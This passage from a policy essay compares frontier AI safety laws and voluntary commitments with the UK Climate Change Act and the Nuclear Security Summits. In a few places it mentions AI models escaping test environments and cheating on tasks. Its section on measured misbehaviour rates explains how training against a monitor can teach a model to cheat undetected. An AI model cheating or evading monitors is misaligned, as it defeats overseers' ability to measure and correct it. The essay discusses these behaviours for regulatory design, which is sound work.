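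| Serious incidents | Act: report without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Monitor and respond; no fixed reporting deadline |

The European Union's AI Act places light duties on all providers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk if a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model does not belong in the category.

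The Act states those duties in only a few lines. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, spends dozens of pages on how to meet them. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while one that does not must still obey the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The EU is using the Basel method of referring to a standard, except that this standard is European and the countries that might copy it did not help write it.

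The Act does not cover models that a developer builds solely for research before putting them on the market, or systems used only for defence or national security. A model that a company never sells and uses only internally can also fall outside the Act. The Code narrows this gap for models that later go on sale, because signatories must also assess risks during development.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. In the act's findings, the legislature said that major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law now requires large developers to publish a framework and explain in it how they take account of national and international standards. They must also send the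 state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which goes further than the EU's rules on internal use.

SB 53's duty to follow the framework has more force than its duty to publish it. If a company writes that it will halt training when a model reaches a certain level of danger, continuing past that level would breach California law. The company can still change the threshold if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 does not require outside audits or state approval before release, and it sets no minimum for what a framework must achieve. It defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so many lesser harms fall outside its main duties.

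New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought most of the text into line with California's SB 53. New York kept a much shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents and created an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers.

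New York is the clearest case of one legislature copying another, and copying made its law weaker in one respect. Neither New York nor California requires developers to keep the most demanding Seoul commitment, to stop when risks are intolerable, unless they have written it into their own frameworks. The EU Code comes somewhat closer. Its signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, although they set the criteria themselves.

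South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. Most of it concerns industrial support, labelling of AI output and "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. A short article on frontier safety requires operators to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and give the results to the science ministry. The implementing decree sets the threshold for these duties at 10²⁶ operations and adds further conditions, including a system's likely effect on life, safety and basic rights. When the law took effect, officials reportedly said that no model yet met all of these criteria. The Act does not require developers to publish a safety framework, although publishing one was the central promise companies made at the summit.

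### The limits of a shared number

The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the other three. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025, when very few had reached 10²⁶. The EU could therefore require a developer to report an incident involving a model that California, New York and South Korea did not treat as frontier AI.

All four laws also share a weakness, which is that they use training compute as a proxy for dangerous capabilities. According to Belfield, governments would prefer to regulate those capabilities directly, but often discover them only after training or even after release, whereas they can know the amount of computation beforehand. The proxy works if bigger training runs keep producing the most capable models. Belfield concedes that the case for using it would be much less compelling if algorithms improved sharply or developers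 could spread training over many sites. A warning came in early 2025, when DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier that it had trained with a few times 10²⁴ operations, below every threshold in the table. The EU can at least designate such a model by decision. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but the legislature has to adopt them.

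Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to harmonise domestic regimes and monitor them. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, which would begin with joint evaluations, move on to agreed safeguards, and eventually try out inspections of data centres. States without a certified regime would lose the right to import the most advanced AI chips, which would give countries a reason to take part. Access to chips would play the same role as access to New York and London did for banks in 1987, probably with more force, since Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies.

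The comparison fails for the US, the country that matters most, because it controls much of the chip supply. A threat to withhold chips could discipline almost any other country. A chip ban would also do little about departures that a government adopts openly and defends, as in European banking. A consistency assessment for AI laws would cost much less than the full agency and could begin with the existing texts. Assessors could establish within weeks that South Korea has no publication duty or that New York's incident deadline is one-fifth as long as California's. It would be harder to establish whether two companies under the same law measure risk in the same way, and the example of the 32 banks suggests that they would not.

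### The British bill

The UK hosted the Bletchley summit, signed its declaration and built the best-known government testing institute, but it has no frontier AI statute. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's legislative plans, ministers said they would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but they then repeatedly delayed it. In mid-2025 they were reportedly planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and by early 2026 they had published neither a draft nor a formal consultation.

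The AI Security Institute, as the testing body is now called, therefore still works by agreement. It can examine a model if the developer grants access, but it has no statutory power to require access. Officials have sometimes argued that this is an advantage because companies share more with a partner than with a regulator. That may well be true of companies that want to cooperate, but a statute would matter for those that don't.

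### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani examined whether companies had kept a set of purely voluntary promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies had accepted eight commitments that the Biden administration negotiated. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model), help users recognise AI-generated content and report their systems' limitations. The text set no deadlines and did not assign anyone to check compliance.

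The researchers broke the eight commitments down into specific, observable actions and searched for public evidence that each company had carried them out. On average, companies scored a little over half of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of compliance. A company might protect its weights very well and have good reasons not to describe how, so actual compliance is probably higher than the scores, perhaps much higher for security. Some commitments also fitted certain companies badly, since not every signatory builds frontier models. But the rubric gives credit for actions that companies would have taken anyway, and the study has no comparison group of similar firms that promised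 nothing, so it cannot show how much the promises changed what companies did.

Even so, it is strong evidence for the narrower point that, two years after a public ceremony with the president, outsiders could not tell whether most signatories had kept one of their most important promises. Publication duties like California's address that problem.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has again chosen voluntary promises. In early August 2026 it met the main developers to settle a framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the framework as voluntary. The government did not publish the rules, which alone would stop the framework from spreading as the Basel standards did, because other legislatures cannot copy unpublished rules.

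The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is at least public. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should establish:

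- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to ensure that models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
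- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks use a similar arrangement. On paper, it is more demanding than the state laws in one respect, because it requires an outside auditor and neither California nor New York does. The clause on hacking responds to cases that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed, in which models got out of their test environments.

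The Accord has no penalties, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". Mascellino reports that the text, which the White House also called a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", leaves room for lawmakers or regulators to make the four layers mandatory one day. The signatories therefore at least acknowledge that the commitments could become binding, but they set no date or condition for that to happen.

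In October the US government's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told AI companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the line "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A company that ignored this instruction might break California's statute on frontier AI, but it would not break a federal one, because Congress has not passed any.

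The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post).

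Dates make a promise easier to check, and anyone will be able to ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. Oddly, though, the auditor arrives up to a month before the standards it is supposed to audit against, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards are also "internal". The Accord commits the companies to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, and if they published the result, Congress or another country's legislature could adopt it. If each company keeps its own standards, the six auditors could each approve a different level of safety.

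### The Senate bill and the attempts to override state law

On the morning of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a mandatory alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). He sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects, and Republican Ted Cruz objected. The Senate never voted on the bill, so the episode is weak evidence of how many senators would support it.

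The bill described in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to adopt safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. The 30-day deadline is twice as long as California's, but advance access for a regulator would go beyond anything in the state laws.

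Warner's co-sponsor Brian Schatz asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of profit. Cruz replied that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that Congress should not legislate hastily. He was working on a separate bill on catastrophic risk with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but those talks had stalled by the day of the signing (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Not all Republicans shared Cruz's objection. The same day, Josh Hawley came out for mandatory testing before release.

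Cruz also insisted that a federal law must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Congress can do this through preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject altogether. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the administration still needs courts to strike down the state laws or Congress to preempt them.

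Later proposals paired an override of state laws with new federal legislation. A draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and write existing federal programmes into statute (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft from September went much further, combining an override of state laws with a legal duty of care for developers and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

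OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (reviewed in Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The plan resembles the Basel sequence on a national scale, with California writing the standard and Congress adopting it.

Developers reasonably complain about overlapping rules, though the complaint is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general because New York has aligned most of its act with California's. What replaces the state laws matters more than the overlap. A federal statute that made SB 53's duties a national minimum and let states add to them would give the Seoul promises more legal force, but one that barred state action and relied on the Accord would make existing legal duties voluntary again. SB 53 partly prepares for the better outcome by letting California accept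 compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own.

Democratic gains in the November midterm elections have changed the bargaining. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) forecasts that the patchwork will survive, although a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe have become more plausible. New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the Accord's first deadline.

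## Statutory targets and independent advisers

The frontier AI laws in California and New York place duties on developers, but a parliament can also place a duty on its own government by writing a target into a statute and requiring ministers to meet it. Britain did this for greenhouse gases in the Climate Change Act 2008. The Act obliges a minister, now the energy secretary, to keep total national emissions under a series of caps, though it does not itself cap any company's emissions. It also created an expert committee to recommend the caps and report on progress.

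Only three MPs voted against the UK's Climate Change Bill at its main stages. It became law in 2008, seven years before the Paris Agreement, and its targets do not depend on what other countries do. When the UK ratified the agreement in 2016, it already had a law for carrying out its commitment, and it tightened that law's main target in 2019.

### How the Act works

The Act originally required British emissions in 2050 to be at least 80% below their 1990 level. In June 2019 Parliament raised the figure to 100%. This target is known as net zero because removals of carbon from the air, for instance by forests, must balance any remaining emissions.

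On the way to 2050, the minister must set carbon budgets, each capping total emissions over five years. A five-year cap leaves room for a severe winter or the temporary closure of a power station. Parliament approves each budget about twelve years before the period begins. Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan (2018) explain in *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* that this long lead gives investors notice and partly shields the decision from short-term politics, since MPs worry less about the immediate effect on their constituents.

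Before ministers set a carbon budget, the Climate Change Committee recommends a level. In 2018 the Committee had eight members, most of them technical experts, and about thirty staff. Ministers may choose a different level but must explain why. The Committee's advice on policy has less legal weight. In a 2023 case about diet and farming, the Court of Appeal held that the minister has no duty to take that advice into account when choosing policies to meet a budget.

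Section 13 of the Act requires the minister to prepare proposals and policies that will enable the country to meet its budgets. Under section 14, the minister must report them to Parliament "as soon as reasonably practicable" after setting a new budget. That phrase sets no date, and the government took 15 months to publish its plan for the fifth budget.

The Committee reports to Parliament on progress each year by the end of June, and the government must reply by 15 October. If emissions exceed a budget, the minister must tell Parliament how later cuts will make up for the excess. The Act contains no fines and relies on political embarrassment and judicial review, in which a court decides whether a minister has acted lawfully.

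### What the High Court ordered in 2022 and 2024

In October 2021 the government published its Net Zero Strategy, a plan for meeting every carbon budget up to the sixth. The sixth budget covers 2033 to 2037 and requires emissions 78% below the 1990 level. Friends of the Earth and two other campaign groups challenged the strategy in the High Court. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth budget, assuming that every policy worked in full. They told the minister this overall result, but not how much each policy would contribute or which policies would make up the missing 5%.

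Holgate's *FoE v BEIS summary* (2022) explains why he ruled against the government. The minister, who alone bears the duty under section 13 of the Climate Change Act 2008, could not judge the risk of missing the carbon budget without knowing how much individual policies were expected to cut emissions. The report to Parliament also had to include this information, so that MPs and the public could understand how the government intended to meet its targets. Holgate rejected the campaigners' claim that the quantified cuts had to add up to 100% of the required reduction. A minister may rely on qualitative judgment for part of the total if that judgment has a proper basis.

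Holgate ordered a new report by the end of March 2023. The strategy stayed in place because the campaigners had not asked the court to quash it. The government later dropped its appeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *R (oao Friends of the Earth) v. Secretary of State*.

The government published its replacement plan on the last permitted day. This time officials told the minister that quantified policies would deliver 97% of the necessary cuts, again assuming that all of them worked in full. But in a chart from the previous autumn, nearly half the required savings were rated "low" or "very low" confidence, and the government's barrister accepted in court that some policies would fall short. In *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State*, Sheldon (2024) held that the decision was irrational in the legal sense, because the evidence did not support the assumption behind it. The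 court gave the energy secretary twelve months to produce another report, according to Leigh Day (2024), the law firm that represented Friends of the Earth.

Sheldon applied only "a low intensity of review" because the minister had to predict events up to 14 years ahead, on matters in which judges have no real expertise. He considered Parliament, with the Committee's help, the proper place to question the policies. The campaigners had also argued that the easy cuts had already been made and that the Committee's own analysis cast doubt on the plan. Sheldon found these points powerful but wrote that, without the error about full delivery, they would not have come close to proving irrationality.

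Together, the rulings show that a court can require a minister to obtain adequate information, reason from it and explain the result to Parliament by a fixed date. Neither judge chose a policy or ordered a cut in emissions. A minister might satisfy such an order with a better analysis of much the same policies. Even so, complying can take a long time. In May 2024, two and a half years after the original strategy, the government still had no lawful plan for the sixth budget. Another group, Carbon Reckoning, was raising money in 2026 for a further case over the government's compliance with the Act.

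### Whether the Act reduced emissions

Britain emitted 36 million tonnes less than its first carbon budget allowed and 384 million tonnes less than its second, a surplus equal to nearly ten months of emissions at the 2016 rate. It also met its third budget, which covered a period that included the pandemic. This is a good record of compliance, but the size of the second surplus may also mean that the second budget was easy to meet.

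Emissions had been falling since well before 2008. Power companies switched from coal to gas in the 1990s, heavy industry shrank, and the financial crisis reduced economic activity just as the first budget began. Fankhauser and colleagues acknowledge this and find it difficult to determine how much the Act contributed. Their main evidence is 33 interviews with officials, politicians, business representatives and experts, supplemented with earlier research.

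The study's best evidence that the Act had an effect comes from electricity. Low-carbon sources supplied 20% of British power in 2008 and 45% in 2016, and the interviewees agreed that the country would have burned much more coal and gas without the Act. But they disagreed about how much of the change was due to an EU directive that also promoted renewable energy. Interviews are better evidence of how the Act changed the way government worked than of how much it cut emissions. One former civil servant recalled that officials could tell reluctant new ministers that the law required them to meet the targets.

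*The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2018) compares the Committee's main recommendations on targets with what Parliament adopted. Parliament accepted the original 2050 target and the first three budgets in full. In 2011 the Treasury and others opposed the recommended fourth budget, but Parliament adopted it on condition of a later review. The government confirmed it in 2014 after the Committee found no reason to change it. However, ministers ignored the Committee's advice to tighten the second and third budgets. Parliament set the fifth budget at the recommended level but left out international shipping, which the Committee wanted to include.

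The Committee had less success with policy. The government responded to every recommendation in the Committee's annual reports, often by offering to "explore" or "consult on" the matter. It did little about some repeated warnings, such as those on low-carbon heating and overheating in buildings.

Averchenkova and colleagues also searched Parliament's official record and found 856 mentions of the Committee between December 2008 and May 2018. Between 2010 and 2017, members mentioned it almost five times as often as the UN's panel of climate scientists. Labour, in opposition for most of that time, accounted for about 60% of the mentions in the House of Commons. The Committee evidently gave the opposition material for questioning ministers. But a count of mentions can't establish that the questions changed any policy, and the researchers do not present their work as a systematic review. Fankhauser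 had also been a member of the Committee, as both studies disclose.

### Climate laws in 133 countries

A comparison across countries can separate a law's effect from other trends better than a history of one country can. Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, counted 1,092 laws aimed at reducing emissions in 133 countries and related them to emissions from 1999 to 2016. The count includes executive orders and major government policies as well as acts of parliament. In simplified form, their model is:

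ln(emissions ÷ GDP) = β₁ × (laws from the past three years) + β₂ × (older laws) + control variables + country effect + year effect

The country effect removes differences that stay constant, such as how sunny a country is. The year effect removes changes common to every country, such as the worldwide fall in the price of solar panels. The control variables include income per head, the business cycle, temperature, imports, the size of the service sector and the rule of law.

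For carbon dioxide, β₁ is −0.0078 and β₂ is −0.0179, so each additional law is associated with emissions per unit of GDP that are 0.78% lower during its first three years and 1.79% lower after that. The effects multiply, so a country with ten laws more than three years old has predicted emissions per unit of GDP about 16% lower than if it had none. The long-term association is stronger where the rule of law is strong, at about 2.4% per law for the highest score in the sample and about 0.3% for the lowest. Acts of parliament account for nearly all of the association, at about 2.5% each in the long term, while executive orders have no statistically significant association with emissions.

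Eskander and Fankhauser then used the model to estimate what each country would have emitted without climate laws. On this estimate, the laws reduced global carbon dioxide emissions by 5.9 billion tonnes in 2016, or roughly 15%, and by about 38 billion tonnes in total since 1999, roughly a year of global emissions. Other versions of the model in the paper's supplement gave totals as low as 27 billion tonnes. CCCEP's *The impact of current climate policies on greenhouse gas emissions* describes the figures as estimates, not measurements.

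This is the strongest of the three studies, but it does not completely solve the problem of existing trends. Suppose a country's coal industry is already in decline, which makes climate laws politically easier to pass. The country effect removes only differences that stay constant over time, and the year effect removes only changes that all countries share, so neither would remove the decline. Unless the control variables captured it, the estimated effect of the laws would include part of the decline. Eskander and Fankhauser argue that the time lags and the variety of laws make a spurious result unlikely. Their main results also held when they added each country's share of renewable energy as a further control.

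The model also counts every law equally, so Britain's Climate Change Act has the same weight as a Brazilian rule on biodiesel. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that climate legislation as a whole reduced emissions, but it does not show whether statutory targets and expert committees work better than ordinary taxes and regulations.

### Targets without policies, and the threat of repeal

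Ministers risk little by setting a target twelve years away, but they can lose votes over the policies needed to reach it. By 2018 the UK was not on track to meet its fourth and fifth carbon budgets. One interviewee complained to Fankhauser and colleagues that the government supported the Climate Change Act but had "got rid of almost all the policies designed to implement it".

Much the same happened with the seventh budget, for 2038 to 2042. In February 2025 the Committee advised an 87% cut by 2040 (Carbon Brief, *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help 'cut household costs by £1,400'*, 2025), and the government adopted that figure in June 2026. Its announcement did not explain how the country would achieve the cut, according to The UK News' *The UK government has set a target of an 87% cut*. That same month the Committee found that the government was not reducing emissions fast enough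 (Environmental Audit Committee, *Progress on climate change mitigation*, 2026). The procedure had produced advice, a target and a report on time, as designed, but the policies were still behind.

MPs approved the seventh budget comfortably, although the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it (Holder, 2026, *'A decisive moment': MPs back new 2040 climate target*). Opposition has grown a lot since 2018, when even critics of the Climate Change Act thought only about 25 MPs would vote against it. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, announced that her party would repeal the Act if it won a majority at the next general election. Ward (2025), in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, disputes her reasons. Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, tabled a motion, scheduled for 2 September 2026, to introduce a repeal bill (UK Parliament, 2026, *Ten Minute Rule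 Motion*). Such motions rarely lead to legislation, but this one kept attention on the pledge. Reform UK also campaigns against net zero (Carbon Brief, 2026, *Factcheck*).

The Act has remained in force for 18 years, under Labour, coalition and Conservative governments. It makes abandoning the targets more awkward, because a government has to change the law in public to do so. But any later parliament can repeal the Act by a simple majority, and could repeal a statutory target for AI safety in the same way.

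### A ceiling on catastrophic risk

Carbon dioxide suits a numerical target unusually well. A tonne warms the climate by the same amount whoever emits it, and officials can estimate most of the national total from records of fuel use. But the total depends on what they count. The first five British carbon budgets left out international aviation and shipping. The official total also covers only emissions produced in Britain, so it falls when a factory moves abroad, even if the factory emits as much as before.

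Catastrophic risk from AI has no standard unit like the tonne for emissions. The natural candidate is a probability. Suppose Parliament capped the annual chance that frontier AI causes a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and divided this equally among five developers. Each would be allowed an annual risk of 1 in 50,000. The combined risk would stay within the cap, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

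It is hard to tell whether a developer is within its allowance. If an event has never happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Confirming in this way that the risk is no more than 1 in 50,000 a year would take about 150,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. Five developers working for ten years provide only 50 such years. Even if nothing went wrong in that time, and all five ran the same constant risk, the record would still be consistent with an annual risk of nearly 6% for each developer, about 3,000 times the allowance.

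Laboratory tests are much quicker, and an evaluator could perhaps run a model through 150,000 scenarios. But a result with no failures would show only that the model rarely fails in those scenarios. To estimate the annual risk of catastrophe from this, the evaluator would also need to know how often similar situations arise outside the laboratory, whether the model behaves the same way there, and how often another safeguard would catch a failure. Nobody can yet estimate these well enough to confirm such a small risk.

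Nuclear regulators do work with probabilities of this size. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for severe damage to a reactor's core. Engineers estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, many of which they know from decades of operation. AI developers have no comparable data on the steps by which a model might escape control or help someone build a weapon. Legislators could still ask them for an estimate, which might reveal what they believe and why. But if permission to release a model depended on the estimate, developers would have a strong incentive to choose optimistic assumptions.

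Dividing the ceiling would cause its own disputes. A sixth developer would reduce everyone's share to 1 in 60,000, and a company with a billion users might want a larger share than one with a million. Some catastrophes could also result from two companies' systems interacting, and it would be unclear whose allowance those should count against.

### Measures that could stand in for risk

Since nobody can measure the risk directly, a legislature might set a target for something it hopes is correlated with the risk. The easiest measure to check is the share of frontier models that an independent evaluator tests before release. A law could require 100% by a certain date, and an auditor could compare test reports with release dates. But a developer could reach 100% by hiring an undemanding evaluator and giving it two days to do the work. The developer could also change the model after the test,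 or use an untested model internally without releasing it. Even a model that failed every test would count towards the target, unless the law also specified which results should stop a release.

Incident rates are closer to actual harm, but they depend heavily on how hard a company looks for incidents. A developer could lower its rate by monitoring less, by classifying serious events as minor, or by dividing the same number of incidents by a larger volume of trivial uses. In the early years of a reporting scheme, a rising rate may mean that companies have begun to notice and report problems they used to miss. A target for fewer reported incidents would then penalise the most honest company. Small incidents also may not have the same causes as catastrophes.

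**Measured misbehaviour rates** are the most promising of the three, partly because evaluators can compare models under the same conditions. Suppose one developer's model cheated on its task in 1% of runs and another's cheated in 50%, in the same scenarios. Given enough runs, a difference that large would be unlikely to be noise, and a regulator could reasonably ask the second developer to explain it.

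Turning such a rate into a legal target is harder. Britain's AI Security Institute counts it as cheating when a model goes outside a task's permitted scope or does something the rules expressly prohibit. It uses another AI system to search the records of each run, and treats its rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise cautions that its cheating figures represent what its review tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model's behaviour. Two agencies with different monitors could therefore assign different rates to the same model.

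A developer could also bring the rate down without making its model safer. It could train the model on scenarios like those in the test, so that the model behaves better in the test but not elsewhere. It could also penalise the model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating. The model might then learn to stop cheating or to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and the measured rate would fall in either case.

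A rate also leaves out scale and severity. If a developer cut its model's cheating rate from 4% to 2% while customers ran four times as many tasks, the number of cheating runs would double. AISI has warned that a steady rate could become more dangerous as models improve, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A more capable model may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

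Independent testing works best as a direct legal duty, with minimum standards for access and time. Incident and misbehaviour rates are more useful as evidence for an expert body than as fixed statutory targets, because the body can investigate why a rate has changed and replace a test once developers have learned to pass it.

### What a frontier AI law could borrow

A law can create an independent committee, require the government to respond to it and set fixed dates even if risk cannot be measured in a single unit. A government could appoint a committee on frontier AI, give it a staff, and require it to report to parliament every year on the main dangers and on whether current policy deals with them. Britain already has much of the technical expertise in AISI, but AISI belongs to a government department, so it is poorly placed to tell Parliament that the department's policy is failing.

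An AI committee would need stronger powers than the Climate Change Committee has. Climate advisers can do much of their work from public statistics, but AI developers hold most of the evidence about their unreleased models. The law would have to give the committee access to that evidence, directly or through a regulator.

An independent AI adviser would also need secure funding. The Climate Change Committee gets most of its money from the departments it scrutinises, and its budget fell by 8% in 2016/17. Averchenkova and colleagues found no sign that this dependence had done damage but considered it a clear shortcoming. Ministers had also been slow to approve new members. Fixing the budget for several years and setting a deadline for filling vacancies would solve both problems fairly cheaply.

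The duty to respond should be stricter than the British one, given how often ministers have promised only to explore a proposal. A statute could require the government to accept or reject each recommendation, with reasons, and to give a date for carrying out those it accepts. For example, if the committee recommended that developers test shutdown mechanisms during training, the minister would have to commit to a rule or publicly defend rejecting it.

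Courts could enforce parts of this procedure. Under reasoning like Holgate's, a minister who approved an AI safety plan without knowing which major risks it failed to address might well lose a judicial review. The same ruling accepted qualitative judgment where figures were unavailable, and much of an AI plan would have to rely on such judgment. But judges who defer to ministers on predictions of emissions in the 2030s would probably defer at least as much on the likelihood that a model escapes control, so a weak but well-explained plan would likely survive a legal challenge.

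The dates in an AI law would have to be much closer together than those in the Climate Change Act. Twelve years' notice makes sense for power stations, which last for decades, but frontier models can change substantially within a year. An AI law would need to require a report at least once a year and let the committee issue urgent advice between reports. It should also set a firm deadline for the government's plan, which the Climate Change Act does not.

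Carbon budgets are unsuitable for AI, partly because of the difficulty of measurement. They also let a government make up for a bad year with a good one, and British ministers have wanted to use the surplus from early budgets to cover shortfalls in later ones. Years without an accident do not make up for a catastrophe in the same way. An AI law would therefore have to set conditions for each model, including models that a developer uses only internally, instead of an allowance that the industry could use up over five years.

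## Review at recurring summits

Governments can oblige one another to report on their progress, without a statute or a court, by agreeing to meet again and compare what each has done. The obligation is similar to that of British ministers, who must report to Parliament on their climate plans. A scheduled summit pushes governments to act mainly because presidents and prime ministers dislike arriving with nothing to announce.

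Once leaders have fixed a date, the officials who prepare for the summit, known as sherpas, ask ministries what the country can offer. It helps if leaders attend in person, because disagreements between departments hold up many measures. The ministry that runs a research reactor may not want to pay for converting it to safer fuel, and often only the head of government can overrule it. Each leader announces a specific pledge and reports on it to the others at the next meeting. Between meetings, somebody has to keep a list of the pledges, because governments fall, officials change jobs, and leaders lose nothing by breaking a promise that nobody remembers.

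### The Nuclear Security Summits

President Barack Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits to keep terrorists from obtaining highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for a nuclear bomb. More than 50 countries took part in the four summits, held in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Governments regarded the security of these materials as each country's own business, so the organisers could not get a treaty with inspections and instead encouraged leaders to bring "house gifts", specific actions their own countries would take.

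*The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) reports that leaders made 60 of these pledges in 2010 and that their governments had fulfilled more than 90% of them by the 2012 summit. *Assessing the Nuclear Security Summit* (Davenport, 2012) summarises a March 2012 count in which the share was about 80%. Governments may have fulfilled some pledges just before the summit, or the two counts may have treated partial progress differently.

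Even the lower figure is impressive for promises with no legal force, but it overstates what the summits caused. Each government chose its own pledge, and a house gift could be something the country had recently completed. Some of the uranium removals that leaders announced had been planned for years, although Cann and colleagues argue that the summits sped them up.

Ukraine shows why speed mattered. It promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium, and had done so before Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

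The summits also helped with ratification, the step at which the Council of Europe's AI convention has stalled. The main treaty on protecting nuclear material covered international transport, and a 2005 amendment extended it to domestic storage and use. Only 18 summit participants had ratified the amendment before the first meeting. Over the next six years, another 26 ratified it as they had pledged, and it entered into force in 2016.

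Governments were reluctant to report on themselves. Before the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit, they rejected a common reporting template, and some objected to reporting on non-binding pledges at all. Yet more than 90% of participants published a progress report in 2012 and again in 2014. The reports varied in quality, and non-governmental organisations did much of the work of tracking them. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) counted more than 935 commitments over the four summits, an average of 18 per country.

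One of the most useful of these was a joint summit promise, eventually made by 36 countries, to write the IAEA's voluntary security guidance into their national regulations, as banking regulators did with the Basel standards.

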